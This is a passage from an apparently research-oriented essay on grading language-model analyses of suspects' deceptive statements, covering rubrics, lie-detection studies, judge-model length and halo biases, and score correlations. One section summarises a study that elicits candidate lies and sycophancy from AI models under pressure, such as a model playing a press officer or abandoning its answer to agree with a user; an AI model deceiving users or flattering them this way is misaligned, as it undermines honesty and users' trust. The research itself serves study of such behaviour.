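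*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends replacing such judgments, where possible, with mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a formal proof through a proof checker. Reasoning about deception has no equivalent check. No program can verify that "might have" is a pretence, so the logic score depends on a grader who knows what the argument has to establish.

### The argument an analysis needs

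To conclude that a suspect lied, an analysis has to establish three premises:

1. Conflict: what the suspect conveyed conflicts with the facts.
2. Knowledge: the suspect knew this.
3. Intent: the suspect meant to mislead the listener.

If all three premises are true, it follows almost by definition that the suspect lied or at least tried to deceive. Strictly, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false, but an analyst can't observe beliefs directly and usually has to start from a conflict with the facts. Each premise has innocent alternatives, and a logical analysis needs a reason for preferring the premise to them.

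The main alternative to conflict is ambiguity. Zhang's sentence is literally true, so any conflict must come from his implying that someone else used the skates or that he did not know who did. But the officer had asked what tools people used, not who used them, so "someone" was a natural enough word to use. A direct follow-up ("Did you use them?") would remove most of the doubt. The facts can also be wrong. The account of the fight comes from a document listing the district prosecutors' accusations against Zhang. The task treats this account as established, but in a real case a suspect who contradicts the prosecution may be right.

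A person can make a false statement without knowing it is false, because of an error or poor memory. If Zhang had wrongly said that Xie kicked Tao, error would be a good explanation, because several people were fighting at once and he may not have seen everything. Error is a much worse explanation for a false statement about what he was holding. Still, memory can be unreliable. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* notes that questioning changes memories as well as retrieving them, so gaps and inconsistencies in an account may have nothing to do with lying. According to *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, an innocent suspect may give a mistaken alibi, realise the error and then arouse suspicion by correcting it.

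It is easier to establish what the suspect knows in the 2024 dataset than in a police station, where officers can't be sure that a suspect knows or remembers the facts. GPT-4 wrote the suspect's lines from the complete list of actions, so the character has the facts available, and any gap in his memory is one that GPT-4 made up.

Fear is the hardest explanation to separate from intent, because it can produce a vague answer with or without an intent to deceive. Zhang may fear saying anything the police could use against him, and hedge without trying to make the officer believe that somebody else held the skates. Or he may fear prison and lie to avoid it. An analysis that mentions fear therefore has to specify what he fears and how that would affect his answer. Honest suspects can be frightened too. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) lists an accusatory style of interviewing,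 the fear of not being believed and the accusation itself as reasons a truthful person might be nervous. If Zhang replied "I don't want to answer that" to the follow-up question, it would suggest that he was holding back, whereas "No" would be strong evidence of intent.

Doubts about the premises accumulate. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of conflict, 90% sure of knowledge if there is a conflict, and 80% sure of intent if both hold. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. It is therefore a logical error to call each premise "highly likely" and then call the lie "certain", even if Zhang did lie.

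### Why the argument is not a deduction

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of inference in terms of a rule, a case and a result. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. For example, if people remember hitting someone with a roller skate, and Zhang hit someone with a roller skate, then Zhang remembers it. If the premises are true, the conclusion must also be true.

Abduction means inferring the case from the rule and the result. For example, people who are hiding something speak vaguely, and Zhang speaks vaguely, so Zhang is hiding something. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because forgetful and frightened people also speak vaguely. Inferring that speakers knew a statement was false can come close to deduction when the statement is about their own actions, but inferring intent nearly always depends on abduction.

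An analyst making a convincing abductive argument has to compare the possible explanations and show that one accounts for the evidence better than the others. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Zhang hiding his part in the attack would explain "someone", "might have" and the mismatch with the file. Poor memory would explain "might have", but not why he would remember the tool and forget holding it. Ambiguity would explain "someone" but not "might have".

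Concealment still doesn't explain why he mentioned the skates. Perhaps he assumed the police already knew about them, but an analyst would need to find support for that in the transcript. On this evidence, concealment is the best explanation, but not by enough to dismiss the others. The claim that Zhang was probably playing down his role has good support, more than the claim that he lied. The published analysis is worded cautiously enough to allow for either.

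### From vague wording to lying

That analysis makes four points.

| Point | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Vague expression | "I remember" and "might have" |
| Lack of specific details | Zhang does not state who used the skates or how |
| Responsibility shifting | "Someone" |
| Contradiction with known facts | The file, according to which Zhang used skates |

All but the last use vague or evasive wording as evidence of lying. They rely on the general assumption that people who speak this way are more likely to be lying, which researchers can test.

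Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), which police forces in many countries use to assess statements, treats a "lack of conviction or memory" as a sign of deceit, but Criteria-Based Content Analysis, another established method, treats it as a sign of truthfulness. In *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016), 117 students each wrote one true and one invented account of a bad experience. A lack of conviction or memory appeared in 18.8% of the true accounts and 16.4% of the invented ones.

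Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an account is invented and then notices this lack of conviction. By these figures, the chance becomes 16.4 ÷ (16.4 + 18.8), or 47%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so in practice the analyst has learned nothing. The only SCAN criterion that differed significantly was a change in wording, such as switching between two words for the same weapon. It appeared in 24.8% of invented accounts and 12.0% of true ones, which would raise the analyst's estimate from 50% to 67%. The students faced no police officer and no punishment, so the numbers may differ in an interrogation.

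The research reviewed in *Strong, but Wrong* indicates that liars are less likely than truth tellers to admit that they have forgotten something. But of the 95 Dutch police officers surveyed, 45% thought liars were more likely to admit this, and only 22% thought they were less likely. A language model that learned about lying from human writing could easily have picked up the belief that liars admit it more.

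The point about missing details has better support. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* (Deeb, Evans and Vrij, 2023) summarises the research as finding that truth tellers give more detailed, plausible and verifiable information than liars. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* argues that recent pessimism about cues comes from data collected almost entirely between 1970 and 1997, and overlooks dozens of later studies of verbal content. But those studies mostly concern people's accounts of events they say they lived through, whereas Zhang gave a one-sentence reply to a question about tools. Missing detail is evidence of lying only where an honest speaker would probably have supplied it, and here an honest bystander might have been just as brief.

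The point about "someone" resembles a popular theory that liars avoid the word "I" to distance themselves from the lie. Research cited by Velutharambath and colleagues suggests that liars use the first person less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones, so a rule learned from Americans may be backwards for a suspect in Tangshan.

The wording becomes much better evidence once the analysis has established that Zhang used the skates himself. An honest onlooker would say "I remember someone might have used roller skates", but it is a strange thing to hear from one of the two men who used them. The published analysis begins with the point that he should have a clearer memory "if he was indeed involved", and establishes only at the end that he was. Lee and Hockenmaier would count this as a fault, because each step in a well-ordered argument relies only on what has already appeared.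 Moving the fact to the beginning would turn three weak points into one fairly strong one. As it stands, the analysis probably belongs at the bottom of the 6–8 band.

### Wording without facts: the DEFABEL study

Velutharambath and colleagues tested how much wording alone can reveal about deception. Their DEFABEL collection has three sets of short arguments on factual questions, two in German (1,031 and 968 texts) and one in English (804 texts). In all their work on belief-based deception, a text is deceptive if its author argues for something they don't believe.

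For the earliest set, participants argued for an assigned claim and then reported whether they believed it. But people who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, which would make the label wrong. For the two later sets, participants therefore first chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten. They confirmed their choice and gave their reasons, then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To make them try harder, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told them the texts would appear on a public forum.

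The team then measured dozens of language features that earlier work had linked to deception, including hedges such as "maybe", modal verbs such as "might" and a shortage of first-person pronouns. The published analysis cites similar features in Zhang's answer as suspicious. None of the measured features correlated to a statistically significant degree with deception in any of the three sets. In four older English datasets, some did, but the correlations were weak, between about −0.2 and 0.3, and a feature that indicated honesty in one dataset could indicate deception in another.

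With their best prompts, language models mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on a measure that accounts for both missed lies and false alarms, where guessing scores about 0.50. One prompt reached 0.73, largely because the model called every text deceptive. The larger models in the study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did not do substantially better. All of these models are old now, but a newer one could do better only if the texts contain some signal that everything in the study missed.

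Mistral's tendency to treat accuracy as a sign of honesty is also a gap in logic, since the prompt stated that authors could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. Mistral classified four texts about camels as honest, although two were deceptive. It praised one author for accurately explaining that the humps store fat and another for accurately explaining that they store water, two explanations that are each coherent alone but contradict each other.

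Even when the facts are right, it is a mistake to infer that an author is honest because a claim is accurate, or lying because it is inaccurate, without considering what the author knew and intended. The same mistake is easy to make when analyzing a suspect's statement.

DEFABEL is a limited guide to interrogations. The participants had little at stake, and Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the task itself hid the signs of lying, since a good persuasive essay reads the same whether or not its author believes it. Readers also had no evidence of what an author knew. The results therefore count against inferring a lie from vagueness alone, but not against inferring one from vagueness about something the speaker must have known.

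### Deception or confusion

Researchers who study lies by AI systems can test knowledge more directly by asking a model the same question twice. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked a model a question neutrally to see what it appeared to believe, then asked again under pressure, for example while the model played a company's press officer. If the answers conflicted, they had a candidate lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings.

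GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates using the complete record, and about 25% of the labels changed. Hopkins and colleagues take this as a sign that deception is hard to distinguish from confusion. Many of the changes involved sycophancy, in which a model abandons its answer to agree with the user. Adding a user's opinion to a prompt sometimes changes the answer at random, towards or away from the user's view, and the original labels counted every random change towards it as a lie. In a related setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

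These figures reflect more than confusion between lies and mistakes, because people disagree about whether giving in to a user is lying, and the judge models often decided that it was not. The reviewed labels are uncertain too. When a person checked about ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with that person on every sycophancy example but on only 60% of the game examples. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. Since this much doubt about a model remains even with repeated questioning and a full record, there should be more doubt when the only evidence is one sentence from a suspect.

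The judge's instructions also show how hard it is to leave intent out. Under them, the judge should not infer intent and should call a statement a lie if it conflicts with the evidence. But the definitions that follow include "deliberately" leaving out important information and mixing true and false information "to mislead", which the judge can't apply without considering what the speaker intended. Another definition covers statements that are technically true but misleading, so a judge could label Zhang's answer a lie without deciding whether he meant to mislead the officer. An analysis that agreed with that label would still need an argument that he intended to mislead.

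## Depth: motives and alternative explanations

Depth is whether an analysis explains why a suspect might have said what he did. Chen and colleagues separate it from completeness because an analysis can restate every fact and add a conclusion without explaining anything. Their rubric has four bands.

| Points | What the analysis is like |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Stays on the surface; ignores underlying reasons and motives; conclusion may be too simple |
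| 3–5 | Tries to explore reasons and motives, but remains shallow or incomplete |
| 6–8 | Analyses reasons and motives in depth; covers various aspects fairly comprehensively |
| 9–10 | Gets to the core of the problem from several angles; profound analysis of motives, with "unique and deep insights" |

Much of this wording only restates "deep", which gives a judge little help in choosing between a 5 and a 6. Depth also overlaps with completeness, since the upper depth bands include comprehensive coverage and the top completeness band includes "further depth". None of the bands requires evidence for a motive.

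### Complete but shallow, deep but incomplete

Here is an invented analysis of Zhang's answer that is complete but shallow:

> Zhang attacked people with roller skates, injuring Ma, Xue and Tao. When the officer asked about tools, Zhang said that "someone might have used roller skates". He did not name himself, and he said "might have" about something he had done, so the statement is probably a lie.

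It covers all four points on the earlier reference list (Zhang's own use of the skates, "someone", "might have" and the injuries), so its completeness is 1.00. But it gives no reason why he would want to mislead the officer, so it belongs in the lowest depth band.

This one is deep but incomplete:

> Zhang used roller skates in the attack, so a full answer would have been a confession. A flat denial was risky too, because the victims could describe the weapon. Saying "someone" let him agree with them without admitting that he used the skates. An onlooker might say "someone" because he did not see who it was, but Zhang knew he had used them himself. The officer should ask him directly whether he did.

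It leaves out "might have" and the injuries, so its completeness is 0.50, or 0.58 with the weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2 from the earlier example. Its depth score should be at least 6. An officer preparing the next interview would probably prefer it, although a prosecutor deciding how serious the attack was would need to know about the injuries.

### What "deep" can mean

The deep analysis does four different things that a grader might reward.

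| Kind of depth | In Zhang's case | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a motive | He wanted to avoid confessing | Whether the file contains the facts behind the motive, but not whether he acted on it |
| Explaining why he chose this lie | Denying that anyone used skates could have contradicted the victims | Whether he could have told the other lie, and whether it was riskier |
| Weighing an innocent explanation | An onlooker might not know who used the skates, but Zhang used them himself | Whether the explanation fits the sentence, and whether the file rules it out |
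| Saying what evidence would decide the matter | Ask him whether he used them | Whether different answers would lead to different conclusions |

Naming a motive is the only one of these clearly included in the 2024 rubric, and it is the easiest to do without thinking. When GPT-4 wrote the interrogations, the suspect's role was to deceive the officer and escape the crime. So "He wanted to avoid punishment" fits all 191 suspects and doesn't help a grader tell a good analysis from a poor one.

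Explaining the choice of lie requires more knowledge of the case. Zhang could have blamed Wang, for example, which would have been half true. But the legal document says Xie had already been sentenced and Wang had a separate case, so the police might have heard their accounts too. Wang could also have blamed Zhang in return. A grader can confirm that Xie and Wang took part, but not what they told the police. It also helps to imagine Zhang telling a different lie. "He wanted to avoid blame" would explain blaming Wang just as well, so it doesn't explain why he said "someone".

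An innocent explanation adds depth only if it is plausible. Suggesting that Zhang might not know what a roller skate is, and then rejecting the idea, adds nothing. The onlooker explanation is better, but the evidence in the file easily rules it out. A more plausible explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the officer asked only about tools, but the deep analysis omits it. A grader with a list of plausible innocent explanations could give the analysis partial credit.

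The call for further evidence is the easiest to check. Asking Zhang whether he used the skates is a useful suggestion because "yes" and "no" would point to different conclusions. The published analysis ends by calling for further investigation, which should earn no credit because it would be good advice for any case.

### Confident speculation

Because the 2024 rubric doesn't ask for evidence, a model could get a high depth score by inventing a motive. Suppose an analysis makes five claims that the case file supports, then adds this:

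> Feng's refusal humiliated Zhang in front of his friends, and the attack restored his standing. He mentions the roller skates because he is secretly proud of them. He hides behind "someone" because he still fears his father's disapproval.

This analysis has several layers of motive and an unusual point of view, which is roughly what the top band requires. But humiliation, standing, pride and Zhang's father don't appear in the file. A strict grader would count four unsupported claims, lowering factual accuracy from 1.00 to 0.56 (5 out of 9). An analyst could then raise the depth score by adding unsupported claims that lower the accuracy score.

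A grader who follows the earlier suggestion and counts only claims that the file or transcript could confirm or refute would leave accuracy at 1.00. This is fairer to honest discussion of motives, but the grader then has to penalise invented motives in the depth score, and the 2024 rubric rewards them there.

There is some evidence that judge models choose informative answers over correct ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing. The study tested questions about images, not motives, but a judge with the same bias could easily score the story about Zhang's father too highly.

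The reply to this objection is that motives are part of what makes a statement a lie. The traditional definition of lying requires an intent to deceive. Chen and colleagues also define the task as explaining both the factual inconsistencies and the intent behind them. If graders gave no credit for motives, models would learn to leave them out, and their analyses would do little to show whether Zhang was being deceptive or just imprecise.

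Strictly, though, a lie requires an intention, not a motive. Zhang's intention would be to make the officer believe that he didn't know who used the skates, and his motive would be whatever he hoped to gain by it. People can lie for no obvious reason, and people with a strong reason to lie often tell the truth. A motive is only evidence of intention, and weak evidence if an honest person would have it too, as with the wish to stay out of prison, which innocent suspects share. A wish to hide one's own use of the skates is better evidence, because only Zhang and Wang had something like that to hide. The reply therefore justifies rewarding motives that come from the facts of the case, but not motives in general.

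### A stricter rubric

A stricter rubric could credit a motive only when the analysis ties it to a fact cited from the file or transcript. German law examiners have a similar rule. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tells its judge model to give no points for "mere buzzwords" that the writer does not define or apply to the case. Here is how the stricter rule would treat four possible motives.

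| Motive | Cited fact | Credit? |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to keep his job | None | No |
| He wanted to avoid blame for the injuries | He used the skates, and the attack injured three people | Yes |
| He wanted to protect Wang | Wang used skates too, and "someone" conceals both men | Yes |
| He despised the police | He stabbed an officer | Yes |

The rule rejects the invented job, but it wrongly accepts the last motive. That motive cites a real stabbing, but contempt for the police doesn't explain why Zhang would say "someone" instead of "I". The rubric therefore needs a second condition, that the cited fact gave him a reason to say this sentence instead of the truth.

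The motive of protecting Wang meets both conditions, but nothing in the file shows that Zhang cared what happened to Wang. An analyst could reasonably write that Zhang may have been protecting Wang, but not that he was. A third condition would be that the analysis expresses no more confidence in the motive than the evidence supports.

These conditions would sometimes exclude a true explanation. If Wang had threatened Zhang but the file didn't mention it, an analyst who guessed this would get no credit. That seems acceptable, because a grader with the same file couldn't tell the correct guess from an invention.

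*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to grade financial research reports. Its judge answers yes-or-no questions about a report and has to cite a passage for every "yes". Many of the required results also have a negative criterion, which describes a plausible but inadequate substitute. For example, a report on an oil company should compare it with named competitors, and it gets zero for that comparison if it gives only an industry average. In deception reasoning, the substitute would be a generic motive, such as guilty people's fear of prison.

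A judge model can still be wrong when it is required to give a citation. Two judge models agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with the first author, a graduate student in finance, was only 0.49 and 0.43. The citations also show only that the report contains the analysis, which may itself be incorrect. Wang and colleagues assess the validity of arguments separately.

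### Depth in other evaluations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also separates depth from completeness. It tests deep research systems on 100 tasks in 22 fields. A report does well on comprehensiveness if it covers the key areas and "does not omit important parts". It does well on depth, which the benchmark calls insight, if it analyses causes, impacts and trends and offers valuable insights. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes the same criterion as covering both analytical depth and the novelty of viewpoints. Rewarding novelty in an accusation is risky, because the most original theory about a suspect often has the least evidence.

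For each task, a judge model writes detailed criteria for each dimension and compares the report with a reference report. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. All 16 systems scored lower for depth than for comprehensiveness, by between 0.03 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) and 5.3 points (GPT-4.1 mini with web search). Matching the reference's coverage was apparently easier than matching its analysis. Gemini's small gap may mean little, because a version of the same system wrote the reference reports.

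Du and colleagues check citations separately from depth, and their results show that a system can score higher for depth but have less reliable citations. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 36.1 for depth, but its sources supported only 39% of the statements it cited them for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search scored 22.8 for depth, and its sources supported 94% of the statements it cited them for.

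Wang and colleagues break depth down into specific questions. A report on an oil producer can list its production, reserves and costs without explaining whether its advantage over other firms will last. To find out what a good report should explain, they collected the questions that recur in 3,079 Chinese financial reports, grouped into 99 types of research. A question counts double if fewer than half of the reports of that type address it, because such questions tend to require deeper analysis. The questions specify what to analyse and leave the conclusion open. For suspects' statements, they might include what the speaker gained by this wording, which innocent explanation is the most plausible, and what evidence would rule it out.

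Scoring depth with a list of questions does make it a kind of completeness, but one that covers explanations as well as facts. The shallow analysis of Zhang's answer would score poorly on such a list even though it covers all four reference points.

In German legal grading, depth mostly means choosing what to emphasise (*Schwerpunktsetzung*), which is worth up to 10 of the 100 points in the rubric that Nagl and colleagues use. An answer earns 9 or 10 if it discusses the main problem at length and easy points briefly, 5 to 7 if it spends too long on minor matters or too little on a major one, and 4 or less if it barely discusses the main problem.

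The hardest question in Zhang's case is whether he meant to mislead the officer or was only answering the question about tools. His use of the skates is an easy point that needs one sentence. The published analysis devotes three of its four points to his wording and offers no innocent explanation, so it would probably score in the middle band. Unlike the 2024 rubric, this standard penalises an analyst for adding material about minor points. It requires somebody to decide beforehand which problem is the hardest, and examiners have a reference solution for that.

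### Whether judges mistake length for depth

A longer analysis has more room for explanation, but it can also look more thoughtful than it is. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether judges prefer longer answers, using 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

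| Judge model | Which answer it tends to prefer | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shorter | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | Almost neutral | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Longer | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Longer | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Longer | +0.44 |

On another 25 pairs, in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore recognise missing content without rewarding padding. None of the five is a current flagship model, and the differences among them suggest that each new judge needs its own test.

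Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. In a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The published analysis of Zhang's answer uses numbered points with headings, so some judges might rate it as deeper than the same reasoning in a paragraph.

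Detailed rubrics seem to reduce the effect of length on scores. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, found almost no correlation between length and quality across 800 reports, and little within most of its 50 tasks. Wang and colleagues found that padding reports did not detectably raise their scores, while deleting relevant passages lowered them. However, the checklist scores of Sharma and colleagues, discussed earlier, rose somewhat with length. None of these results is for depth alone.

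The German exams provide more direct evidence. Nagl and colleagues classified 992 of 6,959 model-written answers (14%) as long but shallow, meaning that they ran to more than 2,000 words but got at most half marks both for depth and for applying the law to the facts. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, therefore did give some long answers low marks for depth. Such answers were most common among the strongest commercial models, at 20.2%, compared with 13.5% for open-weight models, partly because some of the commercial models write more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,796 words and Llama 4 only 709, so Llama 4's answers were rarely long enough to count.

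Another way to reduce the effect of length is to compare only texts of similar length. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared research reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. GPT-4.1 still picked the better of two reports 92% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 75%, so these judges were not relying on length alone. But when GPT-4.1 ranked four reports, it got the whole order right only 33% of the time.

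Replacing the judge model with people would not remove the bias toward longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for judge models. To check whether a grader, human or machine, rewards length, a researcher using the 2024 depth rubric could pad the shallow analysis of Zhang's answer with restated facts to three times its length and see whether the depth score rises.

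## Whether the four scores measure four different things

Four scores are more informative than one only if they can differ. The licence-plate analysis had its facts right, but its reasoning was poor. A grader who gives it 6 for both factual accuracy and logic hides that difference. If a grader always gives matching scores, all four measure the same thing.

Discriminant validity is evidence that scores meant to measure different things do so. Such scores can still be correlated, as height and weight are. An analyst who misreads the case file will probably make false claims and also miss evidence, so factual accuracy and completeness should be somewhat correlated.

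One threat to discriminant validity is halo, in which a grader's overall impression pulls the scores on separate dimensions together. A grader impressed by a confident, tidy analysis of Zhang's answer might give the analysis 8 on all four dimensions without checking who used the skates. Psychologists have documented halo in human ratings since 1920. The judge models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) normally assess one criterion at a time to avoid it.

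Judge models have a similar weakness. They give an answer similar scores on every dimension even when it is objectively weaker on some, a problem *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) calls "criteria entanglement". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the confusion of criteria such as fluency and relevance as a problem of discriminant validity.

### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues report these average scores for the eleven models. Each cell shows GPT-4's score first and the eight paid annotators' score second.

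| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Logic | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 4.00 / 5.12 | 3.56 / 5.00 | 4.33 / 4.90 | 3.44 / 4.70 |
| WizardLM-13B | 5.20 / 5.61 | 4.87 / 5.30 | 6.00 / 5.41 | 4.38 / 5.14 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 5.24 / 4.56 | 5.00 / 4.36 | 6.25 / 4.49 | 4.62 / 4.16 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 5.40 / 5.71 | 5.00 / 5.81 | 6.10 / 5.71 | 5.10 / 5.13 |
| Qwen-14B | 6.00 / 5.91 | 5.60 / 5.80 | 6.70 / 5.42 | 5.20 / 5.40 |
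| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.33 / 6.36 | 5.89 / 6.11 | 6.89 / 5.94 | 5.33 / 5.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.00 / 6.80 | 5.87 / 6.58 | 6.87 / 6.53 | 5.75 / 6.18 |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 6.60 / 6.95 | 6.30 / 6.78 | 7.30 / 6.99 | 5.80 / 6.81 |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.67 / 7.56 | 6.44 / 7.54 | 7.33 / 7.59 | 6.33 / 7.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.11 / 7.56 | 6.89 / 7.51 | 7.67 / 7.37 | 6.56 / 7.23 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.56 / 7.41 | 6.72 / 7.49 | 7.72 / 7.48 | 6.39 / 7.41 |

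GPT-4's average scores correlate with the annotators' at 0.81 for factual accuracy, 0.87 for completeness, 0.80 for logic and 0.89 for depth. A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship. Chen and colleagues take these figures as evidence that automatic grading is reliable. They do not report the correlations between the four dimensions, but readers can calculate them from the averages.

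| Pair of dimensions | GPT-4 | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and completeness | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Factual accuracy and logic | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Factual accuracy and depth | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Completeness and logic | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Completeness and depth | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Logic and depth | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the annotators' scores, a model's average on one dimension is nearly enough to predict its averages on the other three. GPT-4's scores are slightly more distinct across dimensions. Chen and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each dimension, so GPT-4 presumably graded them one at a time. The researchers do not say whether an annotator scored all four dimensions after a single reading, which would encourage a halo effect.

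In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, which uses two methods of measurement. If the dimensions are distinct, GPT-4's depth score should agree better with the annotators' depth score than with their scores for anything else. These are the correlations:

| GPT-4's score | Annotators' factual accuracy | Annotators' completeness | Annotators' logic | Annotators' depth |
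|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | **0.81** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Completeness | 0.88 | **0.87** | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Logic | 0.81 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 |
| Depth | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | **0.89** |

The matching pairs, in bold, don't stand out as they should if the four scores measure different things. GPT-4's depth score predicts how people will rate a model's factual accuracy better than GPT-4's accuracy score does (0.90 against 0.81). With only eleven models, gaps of this size could be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that GPT-4 and the annotators were scoring the same four separate qualities.

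### Gemini 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.5 Pro is the clearest exception. GPT-4 ranked it first for completeness and depth, second for logic, but fifth for factual accuracy. A judge scoring from a single overall impression would not have given it such different ranks.

The annotators ranked Gemini in nearly the opposite way, putting it joint first for factual accuracy, second for completeness, and third for logic and depth. The averages don't show whether GPT-4 noticed factual errors that the annotators missed or marked down correct claims.

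The gap may also rest on very few analyses. All of GPT-4's averages for Gemini, Claude 3 Haiku, GLM-4-9B and ChatGLM2-6B are multiples of one-ninth (6.11, for example, is 55 ÷ 9), which suggests that GPT-4 graded only nine analyses from each. If so, Gemini's accuracy grades added up to five points less than the leader's, and one harsh grade could account for most of that difference.

Without Gemini, the correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and depth scores rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the correlation between its accuracy and completeness scores rises from 0.94 to 0.98. Much of the apparent separation between the dimensions in GPT-4's scores therefore comes from Gemini, a model on which people disagreed with GPT-4.

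### Why eleven averages cannot settle the question

High correlations between averages don't prove a halo effect. Children's average height and average vocabulary both rise with each school year, because older children are taller and know more words. The two averages would correlate at nearly 1 even if every measurement were perfect. The eleven models similarly differ in general ability. Qwen2-7B is newer and better than ChatGLM2-6B, so even a flawless grader would probably rate it higher on all four dimensions.

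Averaging also hides the cases that matter most. Suppose three models each write two analyses, one thorough but shallow and the other deep but full of gaps:

| Model | Deep analysis | Thorough analysis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completeness 2, depth 6 | Completeness 6, depth 2 | Completeness 4, depth 4 |
| B | Completeness 4, depth 8 | Completeness 8, depth 4 | Completeness 6, depth 6 |
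| C | Completeness 6, depth 10 | Completeness 10, depth 6 | Completeness 8, depth 8 |

Completeness and depth correlate at exactly 1.00 across the three models' averages, which makes them look like the same thing, but at −0.20 across the six individual analyses. A grader who gave every analysis by model A a 4 on both scores, every one by B a 6 and every one by C an 8 would produce the same averages but miss every difference between analyses by the same model.

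The correlations also depend on which models are included. Without ChatGLM2-6B, which GPT-4 scored by far the lowest, the correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and depth scores would be 0.82 instead of 0.90, even though GPT-4 would have graded the same way.

This is a general problem with statistics of this kind. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates it for a measure of reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu calculated how consistently the ten points ranked the answers. The result was 0.522 using Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 using the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same figure as Haiku. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the figure from 0.01 to 0.68.

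The annotators' correlations may also be higher because averaging several people's grades reduces random error, which otherwise lowers correlations. The difference between their 0.99 and GPT-4's 0.90 therefore does not establish that people had the stronger halo effect.

### Rubrics that overlap

Even a judge with no halo effect would give correlated scores if it followed the 2024 rubrics faithfully, because each rubric rewards something that another is supposed to measure.

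| Rubric | Points | Wording | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 9–10 | "no obvious errors or omissions" | Completeness |
| Factual accuracy | 5–6 | "lacks thorough or detailed consideration" | Completeness or depth |
| Completeness | 8 | "shows depth and detail" | Depth |
| Logic | 6–8 | "in-depth analysis of key parts of the problem" | Depth |
| Depth | 9–10 | "a high level of logical coherence" | Logic |

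The complete but shallow analysis of Zhang's answer, from the section on depth, makes a short, coherent argument. But the 3–5 band for logic describes reasoning that may lack in-depth analysis, and the band above requires in-depth analysis. A conscientious judge could therefore limit its logic score to 5 solely because it is shallow, and then mark it down again for depth.

This differs from the halo effect because the judge is following the prompt. Rewriting the rubrics would help, but grading the dimensions in separate calls wouldn't.

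Overlapping wording doesn't fully explain the 2024 correlations, though. The rubrics for logic and depth share the most wording, but GPT-4's scores for them correlate less (0.96) than its scores for completeness and logic (0.99), whose rubrics have little in common. General ability, a halo effect or both must also contribute.

### Damaging one quality at a time

One way to rule out general ability is to damage a single text in one respect and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* with 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. They used GPT-4 to write 18 damaged versions of each, and 40 human annotators checked a sample to see which criteria each kind of damage should affect. Judge models then scored the originals and the damaged versions on 11 criteria.

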